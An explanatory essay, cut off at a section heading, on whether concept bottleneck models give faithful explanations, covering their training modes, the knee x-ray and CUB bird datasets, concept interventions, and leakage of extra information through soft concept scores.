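# Concept bottleneck models: do supervised concepts give faithful explanations?

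## What a concept bottleneck model is, and what a faithful explanation requires

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of properties people have names for, such as "bone spur" or "red wing", and then predicts the answer from those properties alone. The usual example is grading osteoarthritis from a knee x-ray. A radiologist looks for bone spurs, a narrowed gap between the bones and hardened bone near the joint, then assigns a grade of severity. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from the pixels, and its internal numbers don't correspond in any obvious way to those signs. A concept bottleneck model predicts a number for each sign first, and the image can affect the grade only through those numbers.

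Concept bottleneck models are attractive because the numbers they compute for each concept look like reasons. Most other methods take a trained network and try to work out what it relied on, whereas in these models the reasons are supposed to be part of the computation. Researchers disagree about whether training on concept labels (the recorded true values of the concepts, usually supplied by people) ensures this, partly because they use the word "faithful" in different senses.

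The name "concept bottleneck model" comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which describes the design as a return to an old idea. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) presented a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. In that system, 65 classifiers scored each face for traits such as "eyeglasses" or "wavy hair", and a final classifier compared the two lists of scores without going back to the photographs. In the same year, *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used 85 attributes to describe 50 kinds of animal. Its system could recognise an animal it had no training pictures of, from a list of the animal's attributes alone. Networks trained to go straight from input to answer soon became more accurate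 than such systems, and the approach drew little attention until Koh and colleagues reported that a modern network could have a concept layer with little or no loss of accuracy. It has spread fast since. Of the hundred or so papers surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

### From x-ray to concepts to grade

Write $x$ for the input, $c$ for the list of its $k$ concept labels and $y$ for the true answer. The concept predictor $g$ turns the input into $k$ concept scores, and the label predictor $f$ turns those scores into an answer:

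$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

The hats distinguish predictions from true values. Koh and colleagues build such a model by taking an existing network, resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and adding a training penalty for each unit whose output differs from its concept label. The trained model predicts the concepts itself, so it doesn't need concept labels for new inputs.

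A toy case with invented weights shows the second step. Suppose there are only two concepts, each with a score between 0 and 1, and suppose the label predictor is linear, meaning that it multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{grade} = 0.2 + 1.0 \times \text{bone spur} + 1.6 \times \text{narrowed joint space}$$

For one x-ray, the concept predictor gives 0.9 for the spur and 0.7 for the narrowing. The grade is then 0.2 + 0.9 + 1.12 = 2.22, on a scale from 0 to 3. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. She changes the 0.9 to 0, the label predictor runs again, and the grade falls to 1.32. Replacing a score in this way is called a concept intervention. It also yields the counterfactual that the model would have predicted a milder grade if the spur score had been zero.

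In this example, we can explain the last step exactly, because the spur score added 0.9 to the grade and the narrowing score added 1.12. Real label predictors can be harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for their bird model but a small three-layer network for their knee model, where the effect of one score may depend on the others. Knab and colleagues therefore say that these models explain themselves only if the label predictor is itself interpretable.

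### Two losses and three ways to train

Training a network means adjusting its weights to make a loss, a numerical measure of error, as small as possible. A concept bottleneck model has two losses. The concept loss $L_{C_j}$ measures how far the score for concept $j$ is from its label, and the task loss $L_Y$ measures how far the final answer is from the true one. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining the two. In the formulas, $i$ indexes training examples, $j$ indexes concepts, and "arg min" means the choice that makes the sum smallest.

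- Independent training fits the two parts separately. The label predictor learns from the true concept labels and never meets a predicted score until the model is in use:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}); y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

- Sequential training fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to the scores that $\hat{g}$ produces:

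$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big)$$

- Joint training fits both parts at once, with a weight $\lambda > 0$ on the concept loss:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Independent and sequential training differ in whether the label predictor learns from true concept labels or from the concept predictor's outputs. For example, a concept predictor might output 0.6 for every knee with a narrowed joint space and 0 for every other knee. An independently trained label predictor that learned a weight of 1.6 from labels of 0 and 1 would add only 0.96 to the grade of a narrowed knee, which is too little. A sequentially trained one learns a weight of about 2.67 to compensate, and gets the grade right. But if a radiologist replaces the 0.6 with the true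 value of 1, the sequential model adds 2.67 and overshoots, while the independent model adds the correct 1.6.

In joint training, errors in the final answer also change the concept scores, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept labels lose their influence and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the concept labels take priority wherever they conflict with the task, and joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. The formula applies the bird value to each of 112 concepts, so their combined weight is 1.12.

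Joint training therefore pushes the concept predictor to produce a spur score that both matches the spur label and helps predict the grade. When these goals conflict, $\lambda$ determines how the optimiser trades one against the other, and nothing in the formula requires the resulting score to keep the meaning of "spur".

### Soft and hard scores

A concept score is soft if it can take any value and hard if the model rounds it to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. In the toy example, rounding changes both 0.9 and 0.7 to 1, which raises the grade from 2.22 to 2.8. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) classifies models by what the label predictor receives in use, which is probabilities in a soft model and binary values in a hard one. An independently trained model is therefore still soft unless it rounds its scores in use, even though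 its label predictor learned from zeros and ones.

A soft score can be a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, or a logit, the raw number of any size from which the network computes the probability. A logit of about 2.2, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.9. Koh and colleagues fed logits to the label predictor in their sequential and joint bird models. This complicates interventions, because a concept label of 1 has no "true logit" to copy in. They instead used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data for a present concept and the 5th percentile for an absent one.

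Most builders choose soft scores because they make the model more accurate. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that soft models perform similarly to unrestricted networks, while the performance of hard models is usually limited. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the loss of accuracy in hard models trained independently to the two parts being unable to communicate during training. Soft scores can also carry leakage, which is information about the answer or other concepts that the true concept label does not contain.

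### Knees and birds

Two datasets recur throughout this literature, and their concept labels differ in ways that affect what an experiment on them can show.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study that follows patients over many years. It is a partnership between the National Institutes of Health and private industry, according to *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, a page from NIAMS, the American research institute for arthritis. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, each data point being one knee at one visit. The model predicts the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which radiologists assign on a scale from 0 to 4. According to the medical review *Osteoarthritis*, the grades are based on the same signs that serve as concepts. Grade 2, for instance, means definite bone spurs with minimal narrowing of the joint space, while grade 4 means massive spurs,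 a severely narrowed or vanished joint space and severe hardening of the bone. This is about as favourable a task as a concept bottleneck model could have, since medicine already defines the answer in terms of the concepts.

The model used ten concepts, labeled separately for each knee: bone spurs in four places, hardened bone in four places, and narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the joint. The study's radiologists assessed spurs and hardening only in people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zeros, so many of the "no bone spur" labels are assumed. A single reader assessed spurs and hardening, while two readers graded the narrowing and overall severity.

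The bird dataset is called CUB. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and paid online workers to label each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, mostly colours, patterns and shapes of particular parts. The workers were not bird experts, and one might label a belly "red" where another would choose "rufous". Koh and colleagues dealt with this noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, for example, every crow is given that label. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112.

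The vote removes noise, but it also makes each label describe the species rather than the bird in the photograph. A bird photographed from behind is still labelled with the belly colour of its species, and a drab female has the same label as a bright male. Because the species determines all 112 values, a concept predictor could achieve perfect accuracy on belly colour by recognising the species from its head. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the model detects the named property in the picture. The knee labels are better in this respect, because two knees with the same grade can have different concept values.

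### Faithful, plausible, accurate

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definition of faithfulness that most later work adopts. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a judge might see a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also distinguishes plausibility from correctness, because an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model got the answer right.

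Accuracy is also distinct from faithfulness. In the x-ray where a flaw in the image resembled a bone spur, the concept score and the grade were both wrong. Yet "the grade was high because the model detected a bone spur" may be a faithful account of the mistake, provided the spur-like shape raised the score. Now suppose a clinic that treats severe cases leaves a metal marker in the corner of its x-rays, and the spur score responds to the marker. Most of those patients do have spurs, so the score and the grade are usually right, and a radiologist would find the same explanation plausible. The explanation is still unfaithful, because the score rose in response to the marker rather than a spur.

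Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" by design needs the same testing as any explanation produced afterwards. They cite attention mechanisms, components of language models that many researchers once read as built-in explanations until experiments cast doubt on them. They also advise against testing faithfulness with human-provided answers, since these reflect what people believe the model ought to do. Yet the standard check for concept bottleneck models, concept accuracy, is a comparison with human labels. This comparison is still useful, because a score that seldom matches the spur labels shouldn't be called "bone spur". But Koh and colleagues themselves note that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can have high concept accuracy on a skewed test set, as in the metal marker example.

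Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be faithful for every input, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats their definition and adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

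### Three links

The sentence "the grade is severe because there is a bone spur" combines three connections, each of which can fail while the others hold.

1. From the concept in the input to its score: does the number called "bone spur" respond to bone spurs in the x-ray?
2. From the score to the output: does the grade change when that number changes, and by as much as the explanation implies?
3. From the concept in the world to the true label: do bone spurs really go with, or cause, severe osteoarthritis?

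Faithfulness concerns detection and use, the connections inside the model. How spurs relate to disease is a medical question, and a faithful explanation may reveal that the model has learned the wrong relationship. Koh and colleagues intervene by changing a predicted value within the model, and they make no claim about what would happen if a doctor changed the knee. In their example, swelling may be an excellent predictor of arthritis, so correcting a wrong swelling score would improve the prediction, even if inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause the disease.

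Research on neural networks more generally makes a similar distinction between detection and use. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, distinguish experiments that change a concept in the input and measure a unit's response from experiments that change the unit and measure the output. Papers on concept bottlenecks often use "faithful" to mean only one of these. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests use by keeping only the concepts that contributed most to a prediction, or removing them, and comparing the effect with that of randomly chosen concepts. *FaCT* (2025) claims both kinds of faithfulness for its own model, with one kind of explanation for what in the image produced each concept and another for what each concept added to the output.

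*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses "faithful" to describe how well a model detects concepts. It studies models in which someone adds a concept layer to a finished network, and counts the layer as faithful if its scores equal the expected value of each true concept given the input, $\mathbb{E}[c \mid x]$. The best guess about a concept draws on everything in the picture, so a score can meet this definition without responding to the concept itself. If nine out of ten knees with a narrowed joint space also have bone spurs, and a shadow hides the place where a spur would be, then the best guess for "bone spur" is about 0.9, based on the narrowing alone. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, an explanation that cites the spur misdescribes what happened. Much of the argument over concept bottleneck models is about which of these two standards the scores have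 to meet.

### Measuring information, and concept sets that fall short

Several of the later arguments need a way to express how much one quantity reveals about another. Mutual information does this in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a fair coin toss is one bit, written $H(A) = 1$. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

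If $B$ is the report of a witness who is always right about the toss, no uncertainty remains and $I(A;B)$ is one bit. If the witness is right nine times out of ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and $I(A;B)$ is about 0.53 bits. If $B$ is the toss of a different coin, $I(A;B)$ is zero.

The conditional form, $I(A;B \mid C)$, measures how much information $B$ adds about $A$ for someone who already knows $C$. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and writes down one number. If the first coin lands heads, the number is 0.9 when the second is heads and 0.8 when it is tails. If the first lands tails, the number is 0.1 or 0.2, again depending on the second. For a person who already knows the first coin, the number gives one bit of information about the second. If the number is rounded to 0 or 1, it adds no information about the second coin. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and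 Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage with this quantity, with the concept label in place of the first coin and the answer in place of the second.

It also gives a precise sense to the idea that a set of concepts falls short. A concept set is incomplete if, even with every concept known exactly, the input would still help to determine the answer:

$$I(y; x \mid c) > 0$$

Knab and colleagues point out that concept bottleneck models are designed on the assumption that the concepts capture everything in the input that bears on the answer. When they don't, the missing information either stops at the bottleneck, which lowers accuracy, or passes through in the concept scores, which may compromise the explanation.

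A set of concepts can be so incomplete that its labels give no information about the answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) considers the task of telling odd digits from even ones when the only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5" and the data contain neither digit, so every concept label is zero. Milder cases occur in ordinary data. Because so many OAI concept labels were assumed to be zero, Koh and colleagues could not use them to distinguish most knees of grade 0 from those of grade 1. They changed the task to fit the concepts by merging the two grades, so the standard knee task has four levels instead of five.

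Face verification is a less certain example. Kumar and colleagues suspected that many cues to a person's identity have no concise description, so they also trained classifiers for unnamed traits, such as how closely a nose resembles that of a particular reference person. Named attributes alone cut the previous best error rate by about 24 per cent, and adding the unnamed traits increased the reduction to about 32 per cent. The named concepts therefore seem incomplete, but the classifiers may instead have detected them poorly. The classifier for wavy hair was right only 64 per cent of the time, and the definition of incompleteness assumes that every concept is known exactly.

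A builder who knows that the concepts are incomplete can add a side channel, a path that carries information from the input to the label predictor without passing through the named concepts. This usually restores accuracy. But as Koh and colleagues explain, nobody can then cleanly change one concept. If a radiologist sets the spur score to zero, information about the spur can still reach the label predictor through the side channel.

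## The view that the architecture makes the explanation faithful

The simplest case for concept bottleneck models is that their design guarantees a faithful explanation. An x-ray can affect the grade only through the concept scores, so anyone who reads the scores can see what the grade depended on. The case rests on a general argument for building models that people can follow, and on experiments with images of knees and birds.

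### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Researchers often fit a second, simpler model to a black box's predictions and call it an explanation. Rudin (2018) objects to this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that the simpler model must be wrong somewhere. If it were completely faithful to the black box, the two would be equal, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

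Even perfect agreement with a model's predictions wouldn't make an explanation faithful. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can make the same predictions as one that doesn't. ProPublica's model could have matched COMPAS's predictions while misdescribing how COMPAS reached them.

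Rudin would rather constrain the original model so that people can follow it. Such models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". One of her examples is a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

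She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth and argues that accurate, interpretable models may be common. A finite dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large, varied collection probably includes one that people can understand. For images, she describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, adds up the weighted similarities, and displays that sum as its explanation.

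Three years later, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) listed concept bottleneck models among the networks that gain interpretability without losing accuracy. But Rudin's argument covers only part of such a model. The three-rule model takes in recorded ages and prior offences, while the label predictor in a concept bottleneck model takes in numbers from a deep network that is as hard to follow as any other. We can read a simple label predictor as we would read the three rules, but an input such as "bone spur" is a short description of a complicated computation, which is the problem Rudin warns about in explanations added afterwards.

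### The argument in two premises

Koh and colleagues write about interpretation and intervention more than about faithfulness, but their reasoning supports this argument:

1. The output depends on the input only through the concept scores.
2. The concept scores match the concepts they are named after.
3. Therefore, the concepts explain the output.

A multi-task network shows why the argument needs premise 1. It predicts the concepts and the answer side by side from the same internal features. Its spur score may describe the x-ray very accurately, but if a radiologist changes the score, the grade stays the same, because the network doesn't compute the grade from the concept scores.

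For premise 2, Koh and colleagues say that interventions are valid to the extent that the predicted concepts align with the true ones. They estimate this alignment by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data, which the model did not train on. A model with perfect concept accuracy on all possible inputs would fully satisfy the premise.

### How accurate the models were

The table gives the main results from Koh and colleagues. Knee errors are root mean square errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake. The grade runs from 0 to 3, and the knee concepts are measured in standard deviations.

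| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| Multi-task network | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. On the bird task, the joint model made 2.4 percentage points more errors than the standard network, while the independent and sequential models made over six points more. The claim of competitive accuracy on birds therefore depends mostly on joint training, which also gives the scores the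 most freedom to diverge from the concepts they are named after.

Koh and colleagues also derive a case in which a bottleneck should help. Suppose that the $k$ concepts are linear functions of $d$ input numbers plus noise with variance $\sigma_C^2$, and that the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance $\sigma_Y^2$. Call a model's excess error the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor, and write $w = \sigma_Y^2 / (\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2)$ for the answer's share of the noise. As the number of training examples grows without limit, the ratio $R$ of the independent bottleneck's excess error to the standard model's satisfies

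$$R \leq w \cdot \frac{k}{d} + (1 - w)$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$, $w$ is about 0.91 and the right-hand side is 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. The noise in the answer disturbs the estimates of only 10 weights instead of 1,000. However, the derivation assumes that the input affects the answer only through the concepts, so it doesn't cover incomplete concept sets.

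However, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) say in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* that concept bottleneck models often lose accuracy and that leakage undermines their faithfulness.

### Comparison with probes

Koh and colleagues tested whether a standard network already represents concepts such as bone spurs clearly enough that training on concept labels might be unnecessary. They used linear probes, which predict each concept from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. On the knee data, the best probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true concept values, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. Probes on a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts without labels, did no better than probes on the standard network.

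On birds, the probes got 9.3 per cent of concepts wrong and the bottleneck models about 3 per cent. Low error rates are easy to reach here, because most bird attributes are absent from most species and a model can often be right by predicting "absent". A more informative measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of "present" predictions that are right with the share of present concepts that the model detects. The bottleneck models scored 0.92 and the probes 0.77.

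So concept training produces scores that match the labels better. Koh and colleagues add that even an accurate probe wouldn't show that the network uses the concept, because it is unclear how to change the network's activity to alter only that concept. In a bottleneck model, the user can change the concept's score and see whether the grade changes.

### What happened when they corrected the scores

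The intervention experiments simulate an expert who corrects the model's concept scores. Koh and colleagues took the corrections from the dataset's labels, so their simulated expert always agrees with the labels.

For knees, they first measured how much correcting each concept alone improved the grade on validation data. They then corrected the concepts of every test x-ray, starting with the most useful. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others before any correction and best once all ten scores were replaced, as expected, since its label predictor was trained on true concept labels. They suggest that a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either alone, but say that only careful studies with people could establish this.

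Two further knee experiments complicate this view. In one, a joint model was trained with the concept weight $\lambda$ reduced from 1 to 0.01. Replacing its concept scores with the true values made the grades slightly worse. The grade still depended on the x-ray only through ten numbers with medical names, but the numbers no longer matched the names well enough for correcting them to help.

In the other, they replaced the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer. Accuracy before correction was similar, but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain. This is awkward for anyone who wants the whole model to be readable, because the linear version is the one that lets us say exactly what each score added. Rudin and colleagues cite the result in warning that the step from concepts to answer often remains a black box. They suggest label predictors that are nonlinear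 but still readable, such as neural versions of decision trees.

For birds, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, so that one answer about wing colour determined "red wing", "black wing" and the rest. They corrected the groups in random order, and accuracy improved substantially only after several groups. A joint model that passed probabilities rather than logits to its label predictor responded better to corrections but had a higher initial error (22.4 per cent instead of 19.9).

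The bird results are hard to interpret, partly because of how the corrections worked. The labels describe the species, so each correction gives the model information about what that species usually looks like, and Koh and colleagues call the results optimistic for this reason. They also set a concept to zero if the photograph didn't show it, which has the opposite effect. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this practice on photographs where the model already had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing. With the zeros, the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. If a black tern's wings are out of view, for example, the label predictor receives a zero for black wings even though the species has them.

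Shin and colleagues also found that results on birds may not carry over to other data. Correcting every concept reduced the error on birds to zero. On SkinCon, a set of skin disease photographs with concept labels from experts, about 29 per cent of the answers were still wrong even after they corrected every concept. They suspect this is partly because the concepts are limited. On artificial data, the final error was zero when they hid no concepts and about 13 per cent when they hid half.

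### How many corrections a user has to make

Two corrections per knee seems a reasonable amount of work, but birds require many more. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a standard model needed an average of 13 corrections per photograph to go from about 68 per cent accuracy to 90. Each correction covers one of 28 groups of attributes. The average of 13 is for a sensible order of correction, starting with the concepts whose scores are closest to 0.5. It took about 24 corrections to reach 93.9 per cent, the accuracy of this sequentially trained model with every group corrected.

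The order in which a user corrects concepts greatly affects how many corrections are needed. Shin and colleagues found that halving the error on birds takes 43 corrections of individual attributes in random order, but only 12 if the user starts with the most uncertain. When the user corrects whole groups of attributes, it takes 11 groups in random order and 7 starting with the most uncertain.

Singhi and colleagues think that corrections are inefficient because each one changes a single concept or group and leaves related ones alone. If a user confirms that the wings are white, the belly is more likely to be white too, but the standard model leaves the belly score unchanged. They trained a small additional network to update the remaining scores after each correction, which reduced the number of corrections needed for 93.9 per cent from about 24 to about 16. However, this complicates the explanation,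 because changing the wing score now changes other scores too, and we can no longer attribute the new answer to the wing alone.

One correction fixes the answer in the cases Koh and colleagues use to illustrate their method, but it was not enough in either of the examples that Singhi and colleagues examine closely. For many birds, then, a counterfactual such as "the model would have got this right if it had been given the correct wing colour" will be false, and the true explanation is a long list of attributes. To supply 13 of them, a user needs to see the bird well, but not necessarily to know its name.

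### Birds on the wrong background

A network might learn to recognise a species by its surroundings. To test this, Koh and colleagues made a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species had a randomly chosen type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test images, they shuffled which background went with which species, so robins might appear on grassy plains instead.

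The standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test birds, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint and independent models and 49.6 per cent for the sequential model. Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to several species sharing each concept. Black wings appear against many backgrounds in training, even if each black-winged species appears against only one, so the background is a poorer guide to the concept than to the species.

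This is good evidence that concept training can reduce reliance on a misleading cue, but weaker evidence that the concept scores respond only to the bird. The concept error was about 7 per cent, roughly twice the error on the original photographs, and the models still misidentified nearly half the birds. The pasting may explain some of these errors, but we would also expect them if the scores still depended partly on the background. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say they wouldn't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. The protection depends on the cue being tied more closely to the answer than to the concepts, but the clinic's metal marker, for example, could predict both well.

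### Testing the premises

A strict bottleneck has no side channel, so Premise 1, that the output depends on the input only through the scores, is true by design and needs no experiment to establish it. If two x-rays produce the same scores, so that $g(x) = g(x')$, then $f(g(x)) = f(g(x'))$ and they must receive the same grade.

But the premise is also true of networks that explain nothing. Koh and colleagues compared their bottleneck models with a standard network that had the same narrow layer, with one unit per concept, but was trained without the concept loss. Its answers also depended on the input only through those units, yet nobody would read the third unit as "bone spur". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) still classes concept bottleneck models as explainable by design. It defines them by how the model divides into parts, and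 deliberately sets aside how the model is trained. Under a definition like that, we know from the architecture where to look for the explanation, but we can learn what it means only from how well the scores match the concepts.

Premise 2, that the scores match the concepts, is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is held-out concept accuracy. On birds, the average concept error is 3.4 per cent, which with 112 concepts comes to nearly four wrong concepts per photograph. If Rudin is right that we can't trust an explanation that is wrong in one case out of ten, a list of reasons with nearly four mistakes should worry us too. A mistaken score can still faithfully report what the label predictor used, but it counts against premise 2 because it doesn't match the concept.

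Concept accuracy also doesn't show why a score is right, as Koh and colleagues concede in their footnote about skewed validation data. Rudin describes a real case in which a network learned to use the word "portable" on x-rays, a sign of the equipment rather than of disease. She says an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, but a concept bottleneck model might not have. If the concept predictor had used the word to raise a score called "fluid in the lung", a doctor would have seen a plausible medical finding and no mention of the equipment.

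A network can also classify every concept correctly while one concept's score carries information about another, as Rudin and colleagues point out in the same survey that praises concept bottleneck models. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue similarly that a unit that can predict a concept may encode more than that concept. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau (2026) therefore splits premise 2 into two requirements, that the model detect each concept accurately and that each score represent only the intended concept, and says that standard designs guarantee neither.

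Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the interventions of Koh and colleagues change only the predicted concept. If a radiologist sets the spur score to zero and the grade falls, she learns that the model's grade depended on that score. The intervention can't show whether the score depended on a spur, because it changes the concept predictor's output without testing how the predictor produced it.

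## The view that concept scores carry more than the concept

A soft concept score can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can match a yes-or-no concept label and still carry other information. Critics of concept bottleneck models argue that trained networks routinely encode such information in the scores, whether or not anyone intended it, which makes explanations in terms of the named concepts misleading.

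### A beak that gives away the species

Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common bird species, A and B, using only the concept "has a beak". Every bird in the data has a beak. The concept predictor gives 0.9 to every photograph of species A and 0.8 to every photograph of species B. Both scores round to 1, so concept accuracy is 100 per cent.

The concept label tells us nothing about the species, so one bit of uncertainty remains once we know it. The score removes that uncertainty completely. By the measure in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the leakage is

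$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

A linear label predictor can use this by multiplying the score by 100, subtracting 85, and predicting A whenever the result is positive. Photographs of A give 5 and photographs of B give −5, so task accuracy is 100 per cent.

Now a user looks at each photograph, sees a beak, and sets the score to its true value of 1. The result is 15 every time, so the model always answers A, and task accuracy falls to 50 per cent. No other replacement value would help, because the model would still give every photograph the same answer, such as A with 0.9 or B with 0.8.

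"Species A, because it has a beak" is a false explanation of this model's prediction, even though the model has a strict bottleneck, perfect concept accuracy and a label predictor that anyone can work through by hand. The prediction depends on whatever in the photograph makes the beak score 0.9 rather than 0.8, and the explanation leaves that out.

In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team because this helps the model predict "male". Such leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly hurt the model's performance.

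### Joint training as the first suspect

Joint training favours scores like these because they reduce the task loss by more than they increase the weighted concept loss. The usual concept loss for a concept that is present is the negative logarithm of its score, so a score of 0.8 instead of 0.9 adds about 0.12 to the loss. This becomes about 0.001 with the concept-loss weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds. Meanwhile, the task loss falls from 0.69, the value for a coin toss between two species, to less than 0.01.

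Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for this effect in the knee data. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared each with a "concept oracle", which predicts the grade from the true value of that concept. If a score carried only its concept, a model that used it shouldn't do much better than the oracle. The oracles had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, while the jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. These single-concept models did almost as well as the joint model with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42.

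Sequential and independent models came much closer to the oracle, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only way to get a model that works as intended. In their results, the sequential model had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the tenth. The differences were small, at most 0.09, but the concept predictor had apparently still passed on some information about the grade, even though it was trained without it.

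### Odd and even digits without a 4 or a 5

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues confirmed this suspicion in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model sequentially on their task of classifying handwritten digits as odd or even. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contained neither digit. A label predictor could only guess from the concept labels, but it got 69 per cent of the test digits right when given the two soft scores.

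The concept predictor had learned to give every digit a low score, but the scores still varied. Mahinpei and colleagues found that they correlated with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, at −0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5". That position is enough to predict whether the digit is odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. The scores had therefore retained a good deal of information about what the digits looked like.

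Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, found much the same with a simpler label predictor, which copies the majority answer of the three training examples with the most similar scores. It was right 67.3 per cent of the time with soft scores and 50.5 per cent with rounded ones. They also made an artificial dataset in which every point has the same concept label, as in the beak example. Accuracy there was 98.1 per cent with soft scores and 47.4 per cent with rounded ones.

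### Why distance from a boundary carries information

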